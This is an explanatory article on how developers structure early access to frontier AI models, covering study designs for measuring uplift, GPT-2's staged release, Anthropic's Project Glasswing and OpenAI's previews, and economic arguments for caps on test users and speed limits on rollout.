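# Structured evaluation of early access to frontier AI systems

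## What is early access to a frontier AI model, and when is it a study?

Early access to an AI model is use of the model by selected people or organisations before its developer makes it generally available. The practice matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers use several names for roughly this category. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury et al., 2026) lists "frontier AI", "general-purpose AI" and "foundation models" among them.

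Developers now often release models with strong hacking skills in this way. In autumn 2026, Google offered Gemini 4 Carbon first to a select group of cybersecurity experts and planned to add others in stages from the 650 partners in its Fairwind Program, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*. Anthropic has its own limited release, Project Glasswing.

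The usual purpose of an early-access programme is protection. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page promises governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies a head start on attackers, which can be useful even if nobody measures it. But while some organisations have the model and others do not, the developer can also find out what the model does when people use it. How much the developer learns depends on how it sets up the programme.

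### Where early access begins and ends

Internal use by the developer's staff is not early access in this sense, though some writers group the two together. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, searched other industries for precedents involving any access to a potentially dangerous product before its public release and commercialisation. These precedents include test marketing, where a company releases a new chemical to a few markets before a wider launch. Test marketing is closer to early access than to internal use, because the users are outsiders with their own work to do.

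Red-teamers are outsiders too, but their task is to make the model misbehave. They can show a developer what might go wrong, but they reveal much less about how often it goes wrong in ordinary work, such as when a programmer fixes a billing system. Government institutes also run their own tests before release. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, a call for applications from researchers, lists internal testing, red-teaming, outside testing organisations and the US and UK institutes as separate activities that early access complements. A government can also approve who gets access without evaluating what they do with the model. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* that OpenAI previewed the model to about 20 partners whom the US government had approved.

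General release is at the far end, where almost anyone can sign up. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) places several conditions between the two ends and estimates the harm from cyberattacks under each. By its estimates for June 2026, internal use was the only condition clearly within the acceptable range for the most advanced models. Access for trusted outsiders could also fall within that range if independent audits showed that the safeguards worked. The paper describes its estimates as provisional and calls for real data to replace them. Early access is one of the few possible sources of such data.

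### A model can pass its tests and still be unevaluated

An unevaluated capability is one whose effects on users and third parties nobody has yet measured well enough to support general release. A capability can be unevaluated even if the model has passed every laboratory test. Most of those tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which a developer scores the model's output. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier research that benchmarks alone poorly predict downstream effects. This is because a person's results with a model depend on what they ask it, whether they notice a wrong answer, and which tools they already had.

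The gap is probably wider for agents, systems that carry out long tasks in many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that agents may behave in ways that developers can hardly anticipate before deployment. Wide use does not close the gap by itself. After almost two years of selling access to its GPT-3 models, OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) large productivity gains on particular tasks and some displaced jobs, but added that "we lack a good understanding of the net effects."

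A net effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the model. For this reason, *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) describes evaluating a deployed model as closer to causal inference than to benchmark testing. The difference is usually called uplift, meaning the change that access to an AI system causes in what people can do. Kelly and colleagues criticise organisations for using the word inconsistently. The UK's institute ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors, while OpenAI has used it for gains from one model version to the next. Although the word suggests improvement, uplift can be zero or negative.

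### Four designs, run on forty hospitals

Suppose a developer has a new coding model, and 40 hospitals have asked for it for their software teams. Before getting access, these teams took an average of 30 days to repair a known security flaw. (The hospitals and their numbers are fictional.) The developer could organise the next six months in four ways, ordered here from least to most structured.

Under **unstructured access**, the developer gives teams accounts and a feedback address without fixing a question, outcome measure or comparison in advance. In an example with 40 teams, 14 send feedback. Most of them are delighted, but one reports that the model deleted a table of operating-theatre bookings. The developer learns that such a deletion can happen, which it might never have thought to test for, but it can't tell how many of the other 26 teams had the same accident or stopped using the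 model in the second week. Enthusiasts report more than other people do, so the feedback is a poor guide to the average user.

**Monitored access** adds a written protocol that specifies what the teams record, who reviews it and what would stop the programme. All 40 teams log every repair and every outage, a panel reads the logs each month, and two outages traced to the model's code would suspend access. At the end, the average repair takes 23 days. The developer can now report rates instead of anecdotes, and it could have caught a common fault early. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) likewise argues for releasing video generators in stages, so that developers can watch real users, spot patterns of misuse and repair safeguards before full release.

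The developer cannot attribute the seven days to the model. A ransomware attack that spring may have frightened every hospital in the country into patching faster. A before-and-after figure combines the model's effect with changes that would have happened anyway. According to Kelly and colleagues, a study with this weakness can still offer useful description, but it cannot support a clear causal claim.

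For a **comparison without randomisation**, the developer needs a control group: comparable participants without the new model, who show what would have happened anyway. It finds 40 hospitals of similar size that never applied. Their repair time fell from 32 days to 30 over the same months. Subtracting one change from the other gives

(30 − 23) − (32 − 30) = 5 days.

This removes whatever affected all hospitals alike. But it gives the model's effect only if the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same pace, which is doubtful because hospitals that volunteer for a new coding model are unusual. They may have recently hired a security chief or found money for more programmers, and so would have improved faster even without the model. The developer can match hospitals on size and budget, but not on factors nobody recorded. The comparison is more believable when something unrelated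 to the users, such as server capacity, determines who gets access first. One of the 16 practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed thought companies were wasting this opportunity, because they often release products in phases anyway.

Under **randomised access**, chance decides who gets the model, when, or with which features. A study of this kind is a randomised controlled trial (RCT). Suppose the developer draws lots among the 40 applicants, so that 20 receive the model now and 20 wait six months. Both groups should then have about the same number of keen hospitals and overworked ones. After six months the average is 23 days in the group offered the model and 26 days in the waiting group, which is three days longer. So in this invented example, the seven-day improvement consisted of two days that every hospital gained, two more that these eager hospitals would have gained anyway, and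 three from the offer of the model.

Some teams will not use the access they are offered. Suppose 15 of the 20 teams with an offer used the model and averaged 21 days, while the five that never opened it averaged 29. The intention-to-treat effect compares all the teams with an offer to all the teams without one, whether or not they used the model. The 20 teams averaged 23 days and the waiting group averaged 26, so the effect is three days. If the offer did nothing for the teams that ignored it, the effect on the teams that used the model is 3 ÷ 0.75 = 4 days. Dropping the five non-users would give a gain of 26 − 21 = 5 days, but teams that never find time for a new tool are probably slow at repairs too, and the waiting group still includes such teams.

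Even with randomisation, a trial with few hospitals gives an imprecise estimate. If hospital averages vary with a standard deviation of six days, the 95% confidence interval around the three-day difference runs from about minus one to plus seven days, so the developer could not rule out that the model had no effect. The result also might not hold for hospitals that would never have applied. And the waiting teams can sign up for a rival's coding assistant, which is far easier than getting a trial drug. If they do, the trial measures what the new model adds to the tools already in use. The developer may well want to know that, but should say that the trial measures this.

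All three quantitative designs are also weak because someone chooses which numbers to report. If the developer tracks ten unrelated outcomes and the model affects none of them, the chance that at least one passes the conventional 5% significance test is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Pre-registration, publishing the outcomes and analysis plan before anyone sees the data, lets readers check whether the headline result was the one the developer set out to measure. Kelly and colleagues would also tighten the test for new causal claims to 0.5%, which would reduce the chance in this example to about 5%.

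### From GPT-2 to early-access programmes

OpenAI ran an early version of this in 2019. In February it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training), but withheld the full model for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the decision an experiment. The company then adopted what it called staged release, publishing progressively larger models with time between them to study the consequences. It released a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November. Some researchers thought this was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing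 AI* (2019).

OpenAI released the small GPT-2 models to the public first. Early access, in the sense used here, went to outside partners who worked with the larger ones, including four research institutions. Cornell University studied how readily people believe synthetic text, the Middlebury Institute studied use by extremists, and two other universities studied bias and detection. Some of this work had proper comparisons. In one Cornell experiment, 72% of a group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. The Cornell team later scored the credibility of three model sizes at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, and OpenAI treated the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model.

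The evidence on actual misuse was much weaker. OpenAI had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far", but admitted that it could not be aware of all threats. In August it had said that malicious use or a partner's finding might change its plans, without saying how bad either would have to be. Judged against the hospital example, GPT-2's release combined careful experiments on readers with fairly open-ended watching of users. The time for watching was also limited, because OpenAI had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model.

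A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Its developer planned to release it in stages, but its parameters leaked 12 days after the first stage. OpenAI moved to an application programming interface (API) with GPT-3 in June 2020. Customers send requests through the API to a model that stays on the company's servers. OpenAI started with a private beta for approved customers, planned to broaden access over time, and kept the power to end anyone's access (OpenAI, 2020).

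*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this arrangement and described the controls it involves, which limit who may use a model and for what, and stop users from copying or altering it. The name can mislead anyone comparing study designs, because Shevlane's structure exists to prevent harm. A developer could vet every customer and log every request without fixing any question in advance, and in the terms used above that access would still be unstructured.

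A developer can learn a lot from such access. OpenAI had prepared for people to use GPT-3 for political disinformation. Among the hundreds who tried to misuse the model, it also found people promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had capped the length of the model's output because it thought long texts were the danger, but it dropped that theory after finding in a pilot study that the caps had little effect on violations.

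OpenAI's later call for safety researchers, which closed on 10 January 2025, was also open-ended. OpenAI invited researchers to try its next frontier models before release and suggested that they build new evaluations or demonstrate dangerous capabilities. A researcher could run a tightly designed experiment, but the call set no common outcome or comparison, and OpenAI said the programme did not replace formal testing.

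People disagree about whether early access should have more structure than this. Some argue that without a comparison it is impossible to tell what access caused, and *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* adds that researchers who experiment on people in the field owe them a design that yields as much knowledge as possible. Others point out that users of GPT-3 did things no protocol would have listed, and that a trial may outlast the model it tests. Brookings, writing about AI in schools, warns against an "RCT or nothing" mindset and recommends quick comparisons of single features.

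## What have recent limited releases been set up to learn?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. This general-purpose model was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use) and writing exploits (code that uses those flaws). Eleven partners joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. In its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

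Anthropic said the purpose was defence. It expected other developers to have similar models before long, and wanted the people responsible for the world's most important software to fix it before then. Partners would search their own systems and open-source code for flaws, and share lessons with each other "to the extent they're able". Within 90 days, Anthropic would publish what it had learned. The announcement did not specify an outcome for every partner to record, a group to compare the partners with, or a result that would stop the programme.

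The partners' contracts may have asked for more, but they also contained confidentiality terms. CNA's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* reports that partners had wanted these terms because they were about to share sensitive findings and worried that attackers would target them. In May, Anthropic loosened the terms so that partners could pass findings and tools to other companies, regulators or the press. Voluntary sharing makes sense for defence, because many companies run the same flawed code. But it is a poor way to collect data, because enthusiasts are more likely to report, as with the hospitals' feedback.

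### More than ten thousand flaws

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, after 45 days. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in total. Most of the roughly 50 partners had each found hundreds. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

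This is good evidence that the model can find serious flaws in software that experts had already searched, but it doesn't show how many of those flaws the partners would have found anyway. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, came closest to a comparison. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. That difference is probably too large to be chance, but Mozilla's engineers may also have searched longer or used better tools the second time. A cleaner test would have run both models on the same code with the same tools and budget.

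Organisations outside the programme were also getting better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Anthropic wrote that Glasswing had prompted many of them to search their own code with publicly available models. In three weeks, users of its Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, one of these models. Anthropic could have used these organisations as a rough control group if it had tracked them in the same way as the partners.

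The update also doesn't report how much money or how many hours the partners spent finding the 10,000 flaws. If they had spent all $100 million of credits by late May, each flaw would have cost up to $10,000 in model use, excluding salaries. If they had spent $5 million, each would have cost at most $500. A hospital deciding whether to buy access would want to know which figure is closer to the truth.

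It also doesn't give results for the partners who found little. If thirty partners had each found 340 serious flaws and twenty had found none, the total would be 10,200, and most partners would still have found hundreds. A later user would need to know whether those twenty had cleaner code, had no staff to run the searches, or had a kind of software that the model didn't work on.

Judging by its public terms, the partner programme was therefore close to the unstructured end of the scale from unstructured to randomised access. Anthropic had a general question and promised a report, but it didn't set a common measure in advance. The results support a claim about what the model can do when experts use it, but they don't support any estimate of uplift, including the tenfold one.

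### What Anthropic's dashboard counts

The most detailed numbers associated with Glasswing come from Anthropic's own work. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it runs a public dashboard that tracks what happened to the results. Because the developer was the user, the scanning is closer to internal use than to early access. The dashboard leaves out flaws partners found in their own code.

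The model first produces a candidate, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis before human review. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the problem. If it is real, the project's maintainers, who are often volunteers, receive a report and decide how to respond. Some candidates skip the review, for instance when maintainers ask to see every candidate.

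| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 (only those the model rated high or critical) | 6,376 (all severities) |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6% of those reviewed) | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The November figures come from the dashboard itself, which shows only the current counts (Anthropic, 2026). For May, the last two rows come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message that copied the dashboard's first counts to a security mailing list. The other May rows come from Anthropic's update. The dashboard covers several Claude models and includes flaws found since November 2025, five months before Glasswing began, so its counts can't be used to assess Mythos Preview alone.

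The confirmation rates are easy to misread. The 90.6% in May was a share of the candidates that people had reviewed, and it meant that the flaw was real, which is a weaker claim than that it was serious. Reviewers confirmed a high or critical rating for only 1,094 of the 1,752, or 62.4%. Anthropic applied this rate to all 6,202 candidates that the model had rated high or critical, and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws:

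6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,870.

The projection works if the unreviewed candidates resemble the reviewed ones. Anthropic did not say whether it chose the reviewed candidates at random. If reviewers started with the most convincing cases, the true number would be lower than projected.

Anthropic's 94.2% rate in November includes duplicates, as well as real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix because they fall outside what the project tries to protect against. The rate can therefore be high even when a lot of work is wasted. That month, Anthropic also lowered three of its totals, mainly because many of the flaws it had reported duplicated its other findings.

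Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November, counting only fixes made after Anthropic sent the report. Some of these fixes might have happened without Anthropic. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found 18 flaws that had been repaired before Anthropic reported them, so other people were evidently finding the same bugs. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches, so the low rate doesn't show that the reports were bad. Users of Claude Security mostly worked on their own code, which is one reason they fixed so many flaws with a weaker model.

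Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, has become Glasswing's most persistent auditor. In November he counted 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, its public list of individual findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares these with all 37,966 candidates, a rate of 0.6%, and calls the result "a staggering failure". But people had reviewed only a sixth of the candidates, and maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about. The dashboard's 12% is a better measure of how often a report leads to a patch, though Garrity's denominator is fair for measuring how much of the model's raw output has so far made software safer.

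The gap between the ledger's 217 fixes and the dashboard's 629 is harder to explain. Garrity found a similar mismatch in September, with 202 fixes in one and 421 in the other, and couldn't reconcile them. He also found that, among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. This difference matters more for Glasswing's headline claim than the fixing rate does, because the 22 May update led with serious flaws and Anthropic published no comparable check on its partners' 10,000 findings.

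Another criticism seems weaker to me than it first looks, again because the comparison is missing. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But we would see the same thing if Glasswing had worked perfectly, since it aimed to fix flaws before anyone could exploit them.

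Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, reviewed 34 reports from Anthropic and concluded that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were real but minor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The other nine were still undecided. Garrity links these reports to OSS Scanner, a service that Anthropic started in October, which leaves the checking to maintainers. The 94.2% applies to findings that a security firm had checked, so both results can be right. But the curl results suggest that unchecked candidates are much less reliable than checked ones.

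Anthropic's secrecy makes all of this difficult to settle. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in June that the company was asking readers to trust it, and that something in the data looked "fishy" (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic has a reasonable excuse, because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. As a partial remedy, it publishes a hash for each finding in the ledger, which is a string of characters computed from the finding's details. When Anthropic later reveals those details, anyone can check that they produce the same string. Like pre-registration, this prevents the company from changing a finding unnoticed, but it can still decide afterwards which totals to put in the headline.

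The open-source scanning comes much nearer to monitored access than the partner programme does, because it has written definitions, outside reviewers and a public record. It provides fairly good evidence that most of the findings that people checked were real, and that people can't check and repair flaws as fast as the models find them.

### Was Glasswing designed to produce information?

Some economists have described Glasswing as a release designed to generate information about risk, and what Anthropic has said and done partly supports this. Anthropic said from the start that it wanted to make models of this kind safe for general use, and it promised to share what it learned. It also changed its plans because of what it saw, and by June it planned to shift its support from finding flaws towards reporting and fixing them.

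But most of the design choices fit a head start better than an experiment. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the expansion of 2 June, which added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access. This is a good way to choose participants if the aim is to protect as many people as possible, but a bad way to learn how dangerous the model would be in general release, because water companies and NATO are among the users least likely to attack a stranger's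 network with it.

The main obstacle to general release was misuse, and Anthropic said in April that it would try out new safeguards against it on a forthcoming Claude Opus model, which carried less risk. So the information that mattered most for the release decision was supposed to come from a different model with different users.

The timing points the same way. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had yet to develop safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level capabilities to everyone. On 9 June it launched two Mythos-class models with safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* (2026). The 150 newcomers can hardly have taught it much in a week. One of the two models, Claude Fable 5, was for broad use and blocked cyber work that could serve attackers as well as defenders. (Anthropic took both models offline within days to comply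 with a US government order.)

Looking back in August, Anthropic again described Glasswing's purpose as giving defenders time. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the programme had given them "a window of time to find and fix vulnerabilities". I think the economists are right that the programme produced information, but wrong that it was designed to do so.

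The August announcement also widened access in a new way, by letting business customers have Claude Mythos 5 scan their code without being able to prompt the model themselves. They received a list of flaws and suggested patches, and a person had to approve each patch. Anthropic presented the arrangement purely as a safeguard, reasoning that someone who sees only these outputs has little chance to steer the model towards an attack. It would also suit a study well, because every customer gets the same narrow service and the developer can count the results.

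On 6 October, Anthropic reorganised direct access into three tiers. The lowest is open to individual researchers as well as companies. The highest, which includes the existing Glasswing members, is for teams that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic and the US government jointly vet its applicants. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires members to let the company retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, unless they already have an exemption. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access if it sees a violation. The programme now has much of what monitored access needs to deal with misuse, but its rules don't require members to record anything that would show whether they repair more flaws than they otherwise would.

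### GPT-5.6 Sol went to about 20 customers

On 26 June, OpenAI announced a preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, limited to roughly 20 customers at the US government's request. OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default. It had not named any of the customers when the Associated Press reported the launch (*OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, carried by the Los Angeles Times).

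OpenAI gave two reasons for agreeing to a short preview. The first was that the preview was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks" while the company worked out a repeatable release process with the government, according to a statement quoted by Combs in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*. The second, which had more to do with learning, was that Sol might pose risks OpenAI had not foreseen, especially if people combined it with other tools. OpenAI cited this uncertainty as a reason for releasing in phases, although it believed that Sol was better at helping people find and fix vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross the company's own risk threshold.

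OpenAI could easily have turned that second reason into a question for the partners. It could have asked each of them to log which tools they connected to Sol and every time the combination did something unexpected, and it could have said in advance what would delay the wider release. It may have done some of this in private. Going by the public terms, the preview was unstructured access with a date in mind and no published measure.

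Such a preview can still reveal a fault that many customers run into within days, but it provides little evidence about whether Sol makes organisations safer. In Glasswing, a high or critical flaw took two weeks on average to patch, so a preview lasting a few weeks would end just as the first repairs came in. Outsiders also can't judge how far the 20 customers' experience would apply to a small company with no security team, because they don't know who the customers were.

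### GPT-6 Astra and its restricted cyber features

In May, OpenAI launched Daybreak, its counterpart to Glasswing. The programme started with GPT-5.5 and an existing security tool, and aimed to build protection into software as people write it and to find flaws afterwards. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* quotes OpenAI's promise to pair the added capability with "trust, verification, proportional safeguards, and accountability". Like Glasswing's security requirements, these are conditions of access that control who uses the model but do not specify what anyone will measure.

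Daybreak became more important in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its risk framework. A limited set of organisations got Astra on 3 September, and OpenAI said on its launch page that paying ChatGPT users would get it over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, and planned to use Daybreak to widen access and relax the safeguards for defenders. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September.

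Astra differs from the other two releases because OpenAI restricted some of the model's features and released the rest. Anthropic had done something similar with Fable 5. This lets most people use the model early but limits what can be learned from their use. Months of use by millions of people can reveal a great deal about how Astra writes, codes and plans. For the restricted capability, it mainly shows how often people try to get round the refusals and how often they succeed. Evidence on what the full version does for defenders has to come from the small group who have it. OpenAI could compare that group with security teams that have only the public version, although vetted testers are probably as unusual as the hospitals that volunteered.

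## When is it worth limiting a release in order to learn?

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, the economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles describe Project Glasswing as a release designed to produce information. They study when a developer should give a new AI system to a few users before everyone else, and to how many. In their account, society accepts some expected harm from the first users in exchange for a chance to learn whether to let everyone have the system.

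### One developer, two periods and an unknown harm

The economic model has one developer, N households and two periods, which stand for the short run and the long run. A household that uses the AI system benefits from it. But every user also harms all the households a little, for instance because the system makes fraud or cyberattacks easier. At the start, nobody knows how large this harm is.

The developer differs from society in two ways. It cares only about the harm that falls on itself, if any, and it expects less harm than society does. Neither side can persuade the other. As evidence of such disagreement, Guerreiro and colleagues cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak openly about threats from AI, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who has dismissed such fears as overblown.

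If society expects the gain to one more user to exceed the total loss to everyone, it should release the system to all households in the first period, because limiting access for a test would only keep something useful from people. If it expects the losses to be larger, it should release nothing, unless the results of a small release could change its mind. In the second period, society releases the system to everyone if the test brought good news and withdraws it if the news was bad. If the test produced no news, society still expects more harm than benefit, so it keeps the system off the market.

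The chance of learning something depends on the number of test users, μ:

π(μ) = (μ/κ)^α if μ is below κ, and 1 otherwise.

Here κ is the smallest number of users that guarantees an answer. The exponent α sets how much each extra user raises the chance of an answer. It lies between 0 and 1, so each extra user adds less than the one before. If α is 0.5, a test with 1% of κ users has a 10% chance of producing an answer, and a test with 25% of κ users has a 50% chance.

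Society should add test users until the last one costs as much in expected harm as the extra chance of an answer is worth. The best test size is then

μ = κ · min{[αΛN/κ]^(1/(1−α)), 1}.

Λ is the ratio of the value of information to the expected net harm from one test user. The value of information is what an answer would be worth per household, given that society can then release the system if the result is good and withhold it if not. Λ also rises with the weight society puts on the long run. The "min" caps the test at κ users, because additional users would provide no more information.

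### A thousand test users or 25,000?

Suppose there are a million households, 100,000 users would guarantee an answer, and α is 0.5. Society gives the two periods equal weight and expects each test user to cause $100 of net harm. An answer would be worth $2 per household, or $2 million in total. Then Λ is 2 ÷ 100 = 0.02, and the best test has

100,000 × (0.5 × 0.02 × 1,000,000 ÷ 100,000)² = 1,000 users.

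This test does $100,000 of expected harm and has a 10% chance of producing an answer worth $2 million. That chance is worth $200,000, so society gains $100,000 on average.

If the developer expected a test user to cost it only $20, its Λ would rise to 0.1 and it would want 25,000 test users. The harm to society from that test would be $2.5 million, in return for a 50% chance of gaining $2 million, so the expected net loss to society would be $1.5 million. A developer that bore none of the harm would skip the test and sell to all million households immediately.

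Now suppose that 25,000 users are enough to guarantee an answer, as they might be with a better study design. Society learns more from each user, so it is worth exposing more of them. Its best test grows from 1,000 users to 4,000, which raises its chance of learning from 10% to 40% and the expected gain from $100,000 to $400,000. If society kept to 1,000 users, its chance of an answer would still double, to 20%.

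These numbers are all illustrative, and reading κ as a measure of study quality is an interpretation. In the economic model, information depends only on the number of users, so a thousand hospital teams that record nothing would provide as much information as a thousand teams in a randomised trial. If the earlier hospital example is correct, that implication is wrong.

The interpretation matters because an uninformative test can lead society to withhold a system that may be harmless. With 1,000 users and the weaker design, the chance of this outcome is 90%. A real developer could run another test, but would already have lost several months.

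### Why a cap works better than a tax

Economists usually propose addressing harm to others with a Pigouvian tax, which is a tax equal to the harm. A government can collect it afterwards, as liability for damage, or beforehand, based on an estimate. Guerreiro and colleagues find that neither kind leads to the right test if developers and regulators disagree and developers' beliefs are private.

Liability would work perfectly if everyone had the same beliefs, because the developer would expect to pay for all the harm that society expects. But suppose the system is worth $100 to each user, society expects $150 of harm per user, and the developer expects only $50. The developer expects to keep $50 per user after paying for the damage, so it releases the system to everyone, even though society expects to lose $50 per user. A developer that is sure its system is harmless ignores liability. The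 problem is worse when a disaster would cost more than the company has, because the company couldn't pay for all of it.

The regulator could instead charge $150 per user in advance, based on its own estimate. This would prevent the immediate general release, but the developer would still choose the wrong test size. An optimistic developer expects the test to go well, so it values the answer more than society does and wants to test on too many people. The regulator could correct this with an extra charge based on the developer's beliefs, but it would have to ask what those beliefs are, and developers could pay less by claiming to be pessimistic. With one tax rate for everyone, some developers would run tests that are too large and others would run tests that are too small.

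A limit on the number of test users avoids the problem. If the regulator allows 1,000, every developer in the economic model goes up to the limit, whatever it privately believes, because each wants at least that many. Once the results are public, the regulator uses its own judgment to either lift the limit or order the developer to withdraw the system, so it doesn't need to know what the developer believes.

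The result depends on no developer being more cautious than society, because a cap can't make a reluctant company test on more people. Guerreiro and colleagues also judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so the policy counts as a success even if the optimistic developer is right about the harm and the cap keeps a good product from nearly a million households. The contrast with taxes is also less sharp than it sounds, since they acknowledge that a tax which confiscates a developer's revenue whenever it departs from the right number would do as well as the cap.

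This ranking of policies depends heavily on the assumption that developers and society disagree. When Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) first circulated *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, they assumed that both had the same beliefs, and the ranking was nearly the reverse. Unlimited liability produced the best outcome. Regulatory approval was not enough, because developers in that version also chose how novel to make their systems, and they still built ones that were too risky. For companies with limited liability, they recommended compulsory testing combined with liability. So anyone who thinks that developers understand the risks better than regulators, and will have to pay for the damage, has much less reason to want an approval step.

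### Quotas that move, and speed limits

In the 2026 paper, everyone sees the test results. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies the harder case where a developer learns in private and the regulator doesn't know what it will learn or how fast. It finds that the best rule for the regulator in the worst case is a fixed entry fee and a hard quota on how far the developer may scale up the technology, with no extra tax below the quota.

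Without a tax on each further step, the developer responds to bad news as it naturally would. The regulator is more cautious, so whenever the developer wants to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too. The quota protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, where the developer grows slightly more confident as long as nothing terrible happens, and carries on when the regulator would stop on the same evidence. They think this is likely for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, such as a pandemic or a market crash, because long periods without a disaster are then normal, even just before one occurs.

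Regulators also learn, so the best quota changes over time, but it should rise or fall only with the regulator's own beliefs. For an early-access programme, this suggests widening access in steps, with each step depending on evidence that the regulator has examined. A developer's assurance that all has gone well is poor evidence, because a weakly optimistic developer would sincerely say the same.

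Adding users doesn't always produce the missing evidence. A thousand extra hospitals in the first month won't show whether their programmers have forgotten how to find bugs by the twelfth. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) therefore distinguishes learning by doing, which comes from scaling up, from learning by waiting, which comes from the passage of time. Learning about some side effects requires both. The paper's rule is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much the technology may grow in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The developer may grow the technology more slowly than the cap allows.

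They prove that this speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across a broad class of developer preferences, however the developer learns. If the technology can take only a finite number of levels, it is also the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator never has a reason to abandon halfway. This matters in practice because a developer that expects the regulator to give in later can plan around the rule from the start.

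Koh and Sanguanmoo derive the speed limit from learning alone, but they add that a slower rollout also gives people time to prepare defences. Providing that time was Glasswing's stated purpose, and it can justify a limited release even if no one learns anything from it.

The same paper concludes in hindsight that it was premature for the 2023 open letter to call for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. The second reason is good, but the first fits poorly with the 2024 paper, since one would also see a few years without significant harm under weak optimism.

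### The case for releasing to everyone

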